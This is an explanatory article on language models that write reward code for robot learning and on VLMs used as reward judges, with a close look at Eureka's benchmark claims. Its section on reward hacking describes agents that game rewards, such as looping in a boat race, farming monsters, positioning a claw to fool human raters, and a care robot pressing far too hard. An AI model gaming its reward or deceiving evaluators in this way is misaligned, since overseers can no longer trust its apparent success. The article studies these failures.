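# Language models writing reward functions and vision-language models as reward sources

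## Reward, fitness and intent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Nothing else guides the training, so this function has to specify the whole task. People have mostly written reward functions by hand, with a lot of trial and error. Since 2023 researchers have passed much of that work to language models, which write the reward function as code, and to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video as well as text and can judge from a picture how well an attempt went.

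### A hand and a cube

A single robot task can introduce the vocabulary. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to turn a cube lying on its palm. The hand receives a target orientation and must turn the cube with its fingers to match it. Each time it succeeds, it receives another target, until the cube falls.

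The policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions. Here it is a neural network that runs about twelve times a second. It takes in the positions of the fingertips and the cube, along with the rotation that still separates the cube from its target, and it puts out a small change of angle for each joint. After each step the reward function returns

r = (angle to the target before the step) − (angle to the target after it),

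plus 5 when the cube reaches the target and minus 20 when the hand drops it.

Training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 5 received 100 steps from now (about eight seconds for this hand) counts for 1.8. Chance affects every attempt, so algorithms work with the expected return, the average over the ways an attempt can go.

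Without discounting, the rotation rewards on the way to one target add up to the starting angle minus the final angle. Rocking the cube back and forth earns no net reward, because losing a degree of progress subtracts exactly the reward that gaining it added.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

A simpler reward would depend only on the finished result. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced a set of simulated test tasks for the same model of hand, uses a sparse reward: 0 on any step where the cube is within 0.1 radians (a little under six degrees) of the target, and −1 on every other step. This reward is hard to misinterpret, but it is also hard to learn from. An untrained hand moving at random almost never reaches the target, so it receives −1 on nearly every step and the algorithm cannot tell promising movements from useless ones.

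Games raise the same difficulty. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes the dungeon game NetHack. A win is easy to detect but so rare that rewarding wins alone gives no usable signal. Researchers therefore usually train on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold.

Terms that reward intermediate progress are called shaping terms, and a reward built from them is a shaped reward. The shaped reward for the 2018 hand had only a few terms. *PTLD* (2026), a recent study of touch-based manipulation, lists many more for turning objects in the hand. Its reward function rewards reducing the rotation distance, each success, a streak of successes, keeping the fingertips in contact and keeping the object centred. It penalises motion and energy use. It also penalises straying from the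 initial finger pose, because the fingers can otherwise curl into positions from which the hand cannot recover. Each term needs a weight, and shaping terms can change which policy is best unless they follow a form known as potential-based shaping.

Designers accept that risk because shaping usually works. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, trained policies on 29 simulated robot tasks under different rewards. A plain task reward (success or failure for manipulation, distance or speed for locomotion) generally produced worse policies than the benchmarks' shaped rewards, even though all the policies were scored on the plain reward. Policies trained on the sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than those trained on the shaped reward alone, possibly because no single weighting suited all the tasks.

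### The reward design problem

If the reward is only a means to a good policy, it makes sense to ask which reward is the best means. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave that question the form which work on language models later took over. They separated the reward from the fitness, the score by which the designer judges the outcome. Write R for a reward function, A for the procedure that trains a policy under it, and F for the fitness. The reward design problem is then to find

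R* = the R that maximises E[F(A(R))],

where E stands for the expected value, since the same reward can yield a better policy in one training run than in the next. In the original version the average also runs over a range of environments. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, restated the problem for programs: given a description of the task in words, produce reward code R for which F(A(R)) is as high as possible.

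The formula contains two nested searches. The inner loop trains a policy from start to finish, which is necessary to compute F(A(R)) for even one candidate reward. The outer loop proposes rewards, compares the resulting policies, and then selects and revises the rewards. The inner loop can require a lot of computation. For example, training the 2018 hand used experience generated on 384 machines with 16 processor cores each.

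The formula also includes the learner A, so the best reward for a task depends on how the agent learns it. The discount factor is part of the learner, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, stresses that it does not enter the fitness. A count of targets reached gives the fiftieth cube target as much credit as the first, even if discounting gives the fiftieth little weight in the return at the start of an attempt.

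Using F itself as the reward can be a poor choice, as an experiment in the 2009 paper shows. A simulated animal lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Singh and colleagues trained learners under 3,240 different reward functions and measured how much fitness each accumulated over a lifetime. The best reward function penalized thirst, giving −0.05 for a step spent hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for a step spent only hungry. It led to more fitness than the best reward function that tracked fitness alone. Some of the other functions rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the animal did not eat often enough.

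So a reward that differs from the fitness may work better than the fitness itself. The useful range was narrow, though. Performance peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04 and fell when the penalty was higher or lower.

### Where the three come apart

Fitness is itself a stand-in for the designer's intent, which designers seldom write down in full. For the cube, the designer might want the hand to turn any requested face upwards, hold it there, and damage neither the cube nor its own fingers.

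The fitness, F, is what researchers can measure. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's state-of-the-art system gives robots humanlike dexterity*, OpenAI's researchers kept setting new targets until the hand dropped the block, spent more than a minute manipulating it, or reached 50 successful rotations. The number of targets reached is a reasonable F, and it differs from the reward of angles, bonuses and penalties that trained the hand.

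Fitness differs from intent wherever the measurement leaves out something the designer wanted. Suppose a success is counted as soon as the cube comes within tolerance of its target. A policy could then score very well by keeping the cube tumbling through one target after another, without ever holding a face still. The count also doesn't measure how hard the fingers squeeze. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for designing rewards, reports an actual case in a simulated care robot. A policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, the human-written reward that comes with the benchmark and was used as the measure of success. At one point, the policy pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

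A small change to a reward function can make it favour behaviour with low fitness. Suppose the designer of the cube task had rewarded closeness instead of progress, giving 1 − d/π at each step, where d is the remaining angle in radians, and had kept the bonus of 5 for reaching the target. A perfect match would give 1 and a cube facing the opposite way would give 0. A hand that stops the cube at 0.15 radians, just outside the tolerance, would get about 0.95 on every step for the rest of the attempt. A hand that completes the turn would get the bonus and then a new target. If the new target is half a turn away and takes 50 steps to reach, the closeness reward averages about 0.5 per step and the bonus adds 0.1, for a total of about 0.6. Training would therefore favour the hand that stops short, even though its fitness is zero. The 2018 reward avoids this problem because it gives nothing for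 a motionless cube. The mistake is easy to make, and human experts make similar ones.

### Reward hacking and failure to learn

Reward hacking means earning high measured reward or fitness without doing what the designer intended. The hand that stops short hacks its reward, and the one that keeps the cube tumbling hacks its fitness. This happened in a 2021 NetHack competition where, as Dharna and colleagues recount, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters without progressing towards a win. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

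An agent may also bypass the task because of a bug in the simulator rather than a fault in the reward function, in which case the remedy is to repair the simulator. Agents can also exploit rewards that come from human judgment. In one experiment, people watched clips of a robot claw and chose the ones that came closer to grasping an object. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to hold it. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

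*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A true reward and a proxy, the imperfect substitute used in training, form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), although the true rewards are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

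This is a demanding standard. If policies may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant. Almost every proxy can therefore be hacked under this definition, whether or not training would find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gets closer to practice by adding a baseline, which is an ordinary policy such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the baseline achieved.

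A policy that merely fails to learn can look just as bad on video. Researchers can tell the cases apart from the numbers if they record the fitness separately from the training reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises, and also look at the behaviour.

| Training reward | Fitness | The cube | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Falls within seconds | Failure to learn |
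| High | Low | Stops just short of the target | Hacking of the reward |
| High | High | Tumbles through targets without a pause | Hacking of the fitness |
| High | High | Turns to the target and stays there | Success |

A hand that keeps still to avoid the penalty for dropping the cube belongs in the top row. Under the 2018 reward it earns 0, far less than it could earn by turning the cube. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of a video-language model as a robot's only source of reward, makes the same distinction for rewards that come from a model's judgment. It, too, treats high perceived success with low true success as reward hacking, and calls a failure "signal-limited" when both are low because the rewards were too flat or too noisy to learn from.

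The difference matters because a policy that has failed to learn may need more training or a denser reward, whereas more training can make a hacking policy worse. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The last two rows of the table have identical numbers, so telling them apart requires watching the cube or using a better measurement.

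### What a model can do in this scheme

Language models and VLMs can fill several roles. A language model acting as an author writes candidate rewards, the R in the formula, usually as short Python functions that the designer can read. A VLM acting as a scorer looks at an image or video and returns a progress score, for example from 1 to 5. A VLM acting as a comparer looks at two attempts and returns a preference label for the better one. A model acting as a verifier decides whether a finished attempt counts as correct. A scorer's or comparer's judgment can be used in either the inner or the outer loop. In the inner loop, it becomes the reward, and the policy trains directly against the model's errors. In the outer loop, it replaces the fitness and determines which candidate reward survives, so the errors affect selection instead. One model can also fill several roles in the same system,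 writing the reward and then judging the resulting policy.

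## How a language model writes and revises reward code

### From templates to whole programs

A language model that writes rewards can have a little freedom or a lot. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave it a little. They wrote a set of reward terms by hand for a four-legged robot and for an arm with a dexterous hand. The model, GPT-4, only chose among the terms and filled in their numbers. Every reward had the form

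R = −(w₁ · n(r₁) + w₂ · n(r₂) + …).

Each r is a residual, which equals zero when the robot meets the term's target exactly. For the height of the robot's body, the residual is h − ψ, the actual height minus a target height. The function n turns the residual into a non-negative size, and w is a weight. The model supplies ψ and w and cannot change the rest.

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, a language model writes reward code in two steps. In the "Motion Descriptor" step, the model completes a template of English sentences about the robot's body. In the "Reward Coder" step, it converts the completed template into function calls that set hand-made reward terms. The project page shows the calls for "Sit like a dog". One sets the torso's height to 0.15 metres and its tilt to 45 degrees, and four more keep the feet on the ground. Google Research's *Language to rewards for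 robotic skill synthesis* explains that models trained on general text could not directly write a reward for a specific robot. Even with the hand-made terms, a model that skipped the description often left out steps. For example, when told to open a drawer, it would reward the open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle.

Yu and colleagues' system uses a planner instead of training a policy. At every control step, the planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest reward, applies the first action, and plans again. The user sees the motion at once and can type a correction. But the researchers had to write a new template for each type of robot, and their rewards could not change over time.

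*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a complete shaped reward instead of relying on fixed terms. The model receives an instruction, a description of the environment as Python classes, and a list of useful functions. If a library of working rewards is available, the system adds the one with the most similar instruction to the prompt as an example. The system runs the code and returns any error message to the model until the code works, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy with the finished reward. A person can watch the result and comment on it, and the model uses the comments to rewrite the code.

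A kettle task shows why free-form code matters. Two simulated hands must hold a kettle and a bucket and pour from the kettle into the bucket. The reference reward includes a term for bringing the spout to the bucket, which switches on only when the fingers of both hands are near their handles. A program can express this condition with a single if-statement. For comparison, Ma and colleagues built a template system in the style of Language to Rewards, in which the model could only specify that two things should be close together, far apart or similarly oriented. Its kettle reward added up six distances, all active from the start. One of them rewarded bringing the kettle's handle close to the bucket's handle, which pouring does not require. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison depends partly on which terms they chose to offer, but any fixed set has some limit of this kind.

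### One round of Eureka

Eureka, the system by Ma and colleagues, combines free code with an automatic search. Each round goes through the same steps.

The model, again GPT-4, first receives a short description of the task and part of the simulator's source code. A script extracts the part that computes the agent's observations, so the prompt shows which variables exist, such as fingertip positions. The prompt omits the existing reward code. The remaining instructions are the same for every task. They include a requirement to return the total reward and the value of each component, and a suggestion to pass components through an exponential function to keep them in a fixed range.

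The model then writes K = 16 candidate rewards independently. Some will crash, but if each had a 50% chance of crashing, all sixteen would crash only about once in 65,000 rounds. Candidates that run can still differ greatly in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces a run of Eureka in which the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. All eight ran, but the best resulting policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

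In the inner loop, Eureka then trains one policy under each working candidate, using the same learning algorithm and settings, and measures each policy's fitness F. For the hand and cube, F is the number of targets reached in a row. Eureka keeps only the candidate with the highest F.

The model cannot tell from a low fitness score which part of the reward failed, so Eureka writes a "reward reflection", a text report listing the value of each component at regular points during training, along with the fitness and the length of the attempts. The model also receives fixed advice on how to respond to these numbers. If success stays near zero, it should rewrite the whole function. It should rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes, and rescale one that is much larger than the others.

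In one example, the reward for a running humanoid had one term for speed and one for posture. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to more than 200, while the posture term stayed near 3.3. The model concluded that posture had little influence. It divided the speed by 5 inside the exponential, which would reduce a term value of 235 to about 3, made a similar change to the posture term, and added a penalty for energy use. Across nine tasks, removing the component values from the report lowered the average score by 28.6%.

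In the last step, called mutation, Eureka puts the latest round's winning code and its reflection back into the prompt, and the model writes sixteen new versions. The prompt includes nothing from earlier rounds, but Eureka stores the best reward from any round and returns it at the end.

### The cube-rotation code

Ma and colleagues print a reward for the cube task together with the edits that accumulated during a search. The first draft has two terms. One compares the cube's orientation q with the target orientation g, each stored as a quaternion, a set of four numbers that describes a rotation. The code multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products to get q·g, and computes

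d = (1 − q·g)/2 and rotation reward = exp(−20d).

A perfect match gives 1, a cube 30 degrees away from its target gives about 0.71, and one 90 degrees away gives about 0.05. The code adds this term to the distance between the cube and the nearest fingertip.

One edit raises a constant from 20 to 30. This lowers the reward to 0.60 at 30 degrees and 0.01 at 90 degrees, so the policy gains more from turning the cube the last part of the way.

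Another edit changes the form of a term. The first draft added the distance between the fingers and the cube to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. The revised term is exp(−10 × distance), which gives 1 at zero distance and 0.37 at ten centimetres. Ma and colleagues present this as a change of functional form, but it also corrects a reversed sign.

The remaining edit introduces a new component, a penalty on the cube's speed of rotation, and gives each part a weight:

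total = 0.5 × rotation reward + 0.3 × distance reward − 0.2 × speed penalty.

The penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5 radians per second. Above that it equals exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), so a cube turning slightly faster than the limit receives almost the full penalty of 1. At 1 radian per second the penalty has fallen to 0.08, and at 3 it is practically zero. The code therefore penalises speeds just above the limit and barely penalises fast spinning, which is the opposite of what the component's name suggests.

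The rotation term is also flawed. Reversing the sign of all four numbers in a quaternion leaves the orientation unchanged, so a perfectly aligned cube can have q = −g. In that case, q·g is −1, d is 1, and the reward is close to zero.

The same kind of penalty appears in a step that the paper records in full. The reward initially had only the rotation term, and the policy trained on it reached a fitness of 9.29. The reflection showed the term levelling off at about 0.34 while the count of successes kept rising. The model wrote that the term was "mostly adequate" and added a speed penalty to encourage stable spinning, with the same reversed shape but a limit of 5 radians per second. Fitness rose to 10.43. Since each candidate gets only one training run, the improvement may be partly due to chance, and it does not show that the penalty made the spinning more stable.

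### What the search costs

Each search runs for five rounds of sixteen candidates, and Ma and colleagues repeat it five times from scratch for every task, because a single search can get stuck with a mediocre reward. The number of policy trainings per task is

16 candidates × 5 rounds × 5 searches = 400.

Candidates that crash slightly reduce the number of training runs. The final reward then gets five more runs, so that its reported score does not rest on one. Across the paper's 29 tasks, the search alone takes up to 11,600 training runs. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, because the simulator also runs on the graphics processors and simulates many copies of the robot practising at once.

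A fixed number of candidates can be split into a few large rounds or many small ones. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32, which supports revising candidates over sampling more of them at once. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks with 16 candidates in total. The split made little difference on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object). Among the seven, pushing an object showed the opposite trend, though within the normal variation between runs. Revision therefore seems to help mostly on tasks where the first candidates fail.

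*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods and found that extra rounds of revision helped less and less. Most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Several methods that followed Eureka are designed to use fewer training runs or to search more broadly.

### Screening, populations, trees and roles

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the outer loop into five stages: generating rewards, checking them, training policies, evaluating the policies, and selecting rewards. Methods can differ at any stage.

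CARD, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, changes the checking stage. The model writes one reward per round, and a policy trains under the first reward as usual. The system stores that policy's attempts and labels each a success or a failure. When the model later revises the reward, CARD first recalculates what the stored attempts would have earned under the new code. The reward passes if

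lowest average reward per step among successes > highest average reward per step among failures.

CARD accepts a reward function if a large enough share of the successful attempts earn a higher average reward per step than the failed ones. It compares averages rather than totals because successful attempts often end early. For example, a success that lasts 40 steps at 0.8 per step totals 32, while a failure that lasts 200 steps at 0.3 per step totals 60 despite its lower average. If a reward function fails this check, CARD returns it to the language model with an explanation, without training on it. After a training run, the model instead receives the training curves and a detailed record of the attempts with the highest and lowest returns.

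This check takes almost no compute compared with training a policy. It needs both successes and failures to compare, so it cannot help on a task that no policy has yet solved. The stored attempts come from earlier policies, so they may not contain the behaviour that a new reward encourages.

REvolve differs from Eureka in its selection stage. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object that Eureka discards every reward except the winner, even though a weak reward may contain one good component. REvolve keeps several separate populations of rewards, called islands. To make a new reward, the system picks an island and then one or two parents, favouring those with high fitness. The model either changes a single component of one parent (mutation) or combines the best components of two (crossover). The new reward joins the island if its fitness is at least the island's average,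 which preserves more variety than requiring it to beat the island's best. Rewards occasionally move between islands.

REvolve also gets its fitness scores from people, who watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds and choose the better one. The Elo system used for chess ratings turns their choices into scores. Hazra and colleagues argue that a designer who could write a good fitness function could write a good reward just as easily. That is plausible for driving, their main example, where good behaviour is hard to quantify. It is less convincing for the cube, where counting successes is easy but shaping the reward is hard.

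Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the rewards of a search in a tree. Each node stores a reward, the reasoning behind it, its fitness and its training report, and its children are revisions of it. To decide which node to revise next, the system starts at the top and moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of

(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ × (√(2 ln(N_parent + 1)/N_child) + v).

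Q reflects the fitness of a reward and its descendants, and N counts visits. The square-root term is larger for branches with fewer visits. If the parent has had 20 visits, the term is 0.78 for a child with 10 visits and 2.47 for a child with one. The weight λ shrinks over time, so the search gradually shifts from exploring to refining the best rewards. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. Gao and colleagues added it because early rewards on hard tasks often all have a fitness near zero, so fitness can't distinguish them.

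The model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways. It can change the reward's structure, change its weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards, reason about the revisions that led to it, or write a new reward that is deliberately unlike the existing ones. The last option counters the tendency to keep adjusting weights.

Eureka builds each new round on the best of the previous round's 16 candidates, even if all of them are worse than the earlier winner. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and always works from those. It also replaces the single prompt with three roles for the model. An Explorer proposes unfamiliar reward terms, a Guardian makes cautious repairs to the current best reward, and an Evolver combines two rewards from the pool. Each round still has 16 candidates, but a schedule gives most of them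 to the Explorer early on and shifts them to the other roles later.

These additions respond to real weaknesses, but it is hard to tell which of them help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* added 30 design choices one at a time to simpler methods, and only four clearly helped. One of the four was showing the model its last four turns, which fits the criticism of Eureka's memory. Adding islands or a larger population did not clearly help, although REvolve as a whole did well in the same study.

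### With and without the fitness

All of these searches need a way to judge a trained policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls a method supervised if it uses the benchmark's fitness score during the search and unsupervised if it never has access to that score. These terms have a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in machine learning, and an unsupervised method may still rely on a person's comments. RDA, from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), is unsupervised and uses a VLM to judge trained policies.

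| Method | What ranks the candidates | What the next revision starts from | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | Nothing; a person may comment | The current reward | Unsupervised |
| Eureka | Fitness | The latest round's winner | Supervised |
| CARD | Nothing; the model is shown success rates | The current reward and the full dialogue | Supervised |
| REvolve | Human preferences, or fitness in an automated version | Parents from one island | Supervised in the automated version |
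| RF-Agent | Fitness, plus the model's own estimate | A node chosen by tree search | Supervised |
| R²E | Fitness | The pool of five best rewards | Supervised |
| RDA | A VLM's scores | The latest round's winner | Unsupervised |

RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks. For a humanoid delivering a package, these are walking to the package, standing behind it, touching it and pushing it to the target. GPT-5 writes candidate rewards with one component per subtask, and a policy is trained on each candidate. GPT-5 then scores progress on each subtask from videos of the policy, giving a number between 0 and 1 and a reason. In one example, the humanoid gets 0.8 because it comes near the package but does not get behind it. RDA averages the scores over all subtasks and videos and selects the candidate with the highest average. The reasons go into a summary of recurring failures, which GPT-5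 uses to revise the reward and any unclear subtasks. A search has five rounds, with four candidates per round for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoid tasks, so it requires training 20 or 40 policies.

Lee and colleagues designed RDA this way because different behaviours can produce the same numbers. A humanoid that throws the package to the target can have the same success rate as one that pushes it there, and Eureka's reflection doesn't describe the motion. A judge watching the video can notice the throw and explain what was wrong with it.

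The average gives every subtask equal weight. With four subtasks, a humanoid that walks up to the package, stands behind it and touches it, but never moves it, would still score 0.75. Scores are also harder to compare across rounds when the model rewrites a subtask, because the next set of policies is judged by a different standard. RDA still picks its final reward from all the rounds together.

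## Measured gains on dexterous robot tasks

The searches described above train dozens or hundreds of policies per task, which is worthwhile only if the resulting rewards beat the ones people write. Most claims that they do go back to Eureka, whose 2023 paper has "human-level reward design" in its title. The phrase refers to a comparison in simulation. Ma and colleagues trained some policies on the best reward a search had found and others on the human-written reward that came with the benchmark, then compared the two groups by the benchmark's own fitness measure.

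### Eureka's results

The comparison covers 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks come from the simulator Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole on a cart to turning a cube in a robot hand. The other twenty come from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which a pair of five-fingered hands performs tasks such as throwing an object from one palm to the other, taking the cap off a bottle or stacking two blocks. Fitness on these twenty is the success rate. A throw succeeds if the object ends up within 3 centimetres of its target.

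Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, for a total of 24 out of 29 (83%). The human reward did better on the other five. According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, but that figure appears to include ties, since the detailed results include tasks where Eureka "exceeds or performs on par".

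The generated rewards differed from the human-written ones. Ma and colleagues computed both on the same training data for the Isaac Gym tasks and found mostly weak correlations, which were weaker still on harder tasks. One generated reward for the cube task had a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward but scored 45% higher. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation for the results, since both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended.

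### What the 52% measures

The paper's other headline figure is an average improvement of 52%. Fitness has different units on different tasks (metres, seconds, success rates), so Ma and colleagues first converted each result into a normalised score:

normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|.

Here "method" is the fitness reached with the generated reward, "human" is the fitness reached with the human reward, and "sparse" is the fitness reached with the fitness measure itself as the reward. A score of 0 means the generated reward did no better than the sparse reward, and 1 means it did as well as the human reward.

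Gao and colleagues, who developed the tree-search method RF-Agent, reran Eureka with GPT-4o on seven of the Isaac Gym tasks and published all the numbers needed for the formula. On the cube task with the five-fingered Shadow Hand, training with the sparse reward led to 0.04 targets in a row, compared with 8.56 for the human reward and 12.27 for Eureka. Eureka's normalised score is therefore (12.27 − 0.04)/(8.56 − 0.04) = 1.44, a 44% improvement over the human reward. The table gives the raw results, with normalised scores in brackets.

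| Task | Sparse | Human | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 (0.85) | 7.10 (1.05) |
| Quadruped, following a set velocity | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 (1.01) | −0.01 (1.01) |
| Humanoid, running | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 (0.84) | 6.37 (1.17) |
| Quadcopter, hovering | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 (1.04) | −0.03 (1.04) |
| Allegro Hand, turning an object | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 (1.98) | 24.04 (2.11) |
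| Robot arm, opening a cabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 (6.86) | 0.79 (10.71) |
| Shadow Hand, turning a cube | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 (1.44) | 14.09 (1.65) |

In the cabinet row, a small denominator inflates the score. The human reward opened the cabinet in 11% of attempts and the sparse reward in 4%, so the formula divides by 0.07. RF-Agent's success rate of 79% is a large improvement, but a score of 10.71 exaggerates it next to the other rows. The score is also sensitive to variation in the human result, which had a standard deviation of 0.07 between training runs, as large as the denominator. If the human reward had reached 18%, RF-Agent's score would have been 5.4. The cabinet task also dominates the averages, which are 2.68 for RF-Agent and 2.00 for Eureka across all seven tasks, but 1.34 and 1.19 without it.

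One of Eureka's own cabinet rewards scored 11.98 in the original paper. To limit such outliers, Ma and colleagues restricted each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit lowers the average, while the lower limit raises it because a task on which Eureka did worse than the sparse reward counts as 0 instead of a negative number. Even with the upper limit, a single task at 3 contributes (3 − 1)/29, or about 7 of the 52 percentage points. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of the gain on a typical task, and the raw success rates are more informative where they exist.

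### How even the comparison was

For each task, the comparison is between one reward function written by the researchers who designed the task and the best of up to 400 candidates from Eureka. This greatly favours Eureka. People also revise their rewards, but probably not hundreds of times against the same fitness measure.

The reported Eureka score is also the best of five separate searches, so someone who runs a single search should expect a lower score. When Gao and colleagues reran Eureka with 80 candidates, the size of one search, it fell short of the human reward on the ant and humanoid running tasks, although the original paper reported no losses on Isaac Gym. With the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, it averaged only 0.63 over the seven tasks. Neither rerun used the original GPT-4, so the model may explain part of the gap.

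Eureka also had the advantage of selecting rewards during its search by the same fitness measure that later decided the comparison. The people who wrote the human rewards may have had other aims as well. The five fresh training runs at the end remove the luck of a single run, but not this advantage.

Ma and colleagues trained all policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without changing the settings that the benchmarks' developers had tuned to make the human rewards work well. These settings favour the human rewards, though Eureka could partly compensate because its search kept rewards that worked with them.

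The same scoring rule applies to Eureka's rewards and the human ones, but it probably helps Eureka slightly. Each training run's score is its highest fitness at any of ten checkpoints, so a policy that swings between 60% and 90% success scores 90% and beats one that stays at 85%. On the two-handed tasks, training was less smooth under Eureka's rewards than under the human ones, so Eureka had more to gain from this rule.

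The quality of the human rewards may matter more than any of these details. On the kettle task, the human reward led to a success rate of only 11%, and a training log in Eureka's paper shows a likely reason. The term for bringing the spout to the bucket switches on only if, for each hand, the distances from the five fingertips to the handle add up to less than 0.7. For the left hand the sum averaged 0.88, so the term was usually off and averaged 0.03 out of a possible 0.5. When Ma and colleagues started a search from this human reward, one round of revision produced a reward with a 91% success rate.

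The Eureka paper repeated the experiment on several other two-handed tasks. In every case, Eureka starting from the human reward did better than both the human reward alone and Eureka starting from scratch. The paper suggests that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. This means that "human-level" is a low bar on some of these tasks.

### What the search itself contributes

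The Eureka paper's two main ablations, tests that remove one part of the system at a time, produced two of the results reported above. Removing component values caused the 28.6% drop, which was greater for robots with many joints. Two rounds of 16 did better than one round of 32 on both benchmarks.

Later evidence weakens the case for repeated rounds, at least on easier tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gave Eureka a budget of 80 candidate rewards on each of ten robot-arm tasks. A single round of 80 did no worse than five rounds of 16, with an average success rate 0.01 higher (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.02). On the three tasks that still left room for improvement, the difference was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). Newer models may write better first drafts, which would leave less for later rounds to fix. A large first round may also be likely to contain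 a good reward.

The same study measured how far each round's best reward was from the human reference reward, on a scale where 0 means that both favour the same policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On the arm tasks, most methods' rewards started at about 0.2 and moved slightly further away over five rounds. The distance was almost unrelated to the benchmark score. When revision helps, it does not bring the reward closer to the human reference.

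### Pen spinning

Eureka's best-known demonstration is a simulated Shadow Hand that spins a pen between its fingers. The task has no human-written reward for comparison, so the result is evidence of what the method can achieve, but not of whether it writes better rewards than an expert.

Ma and colleagues replaced the cube in the standard hand task with a pen and left the physics unchanged. They described a spinning trick as a sequence of target orientations. When the pen comes close enough to one target, the next one appears. A full pass through the sequence counts as one cycle, and the hand repeats the cycle until time runs out.

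A policy trained on this sequence from scratch could not complete a single cycle, so the researchers used a curriculum, training on an easier task first. Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and they used it to train a policy on that task. They then continued training the same policy, under the same reward, on the spinning sequence, and it learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained only on the first stage could not complete a cycle either.

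Eureka generated a reward good enough to train the policy in both stages, but the result also depended on people, who chose the two stages and the target orientations.

### Later results on the two-handed tasks

Two later projects used the same two-handed benchmark. Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on ten of the twenty tasks, with GPT-4o-mini writing the rewards and a budget of 512 candidates per method. They grouped the tasks by how well the human-written reward performs. On tasks where it performs well, RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it, while Eureka and REvolve reached less than half its success rate on three tasks: placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. On tasks where it performs badly, such as pouring from the kettle and closing a door, all three methods did well and RF-Agent usually led.

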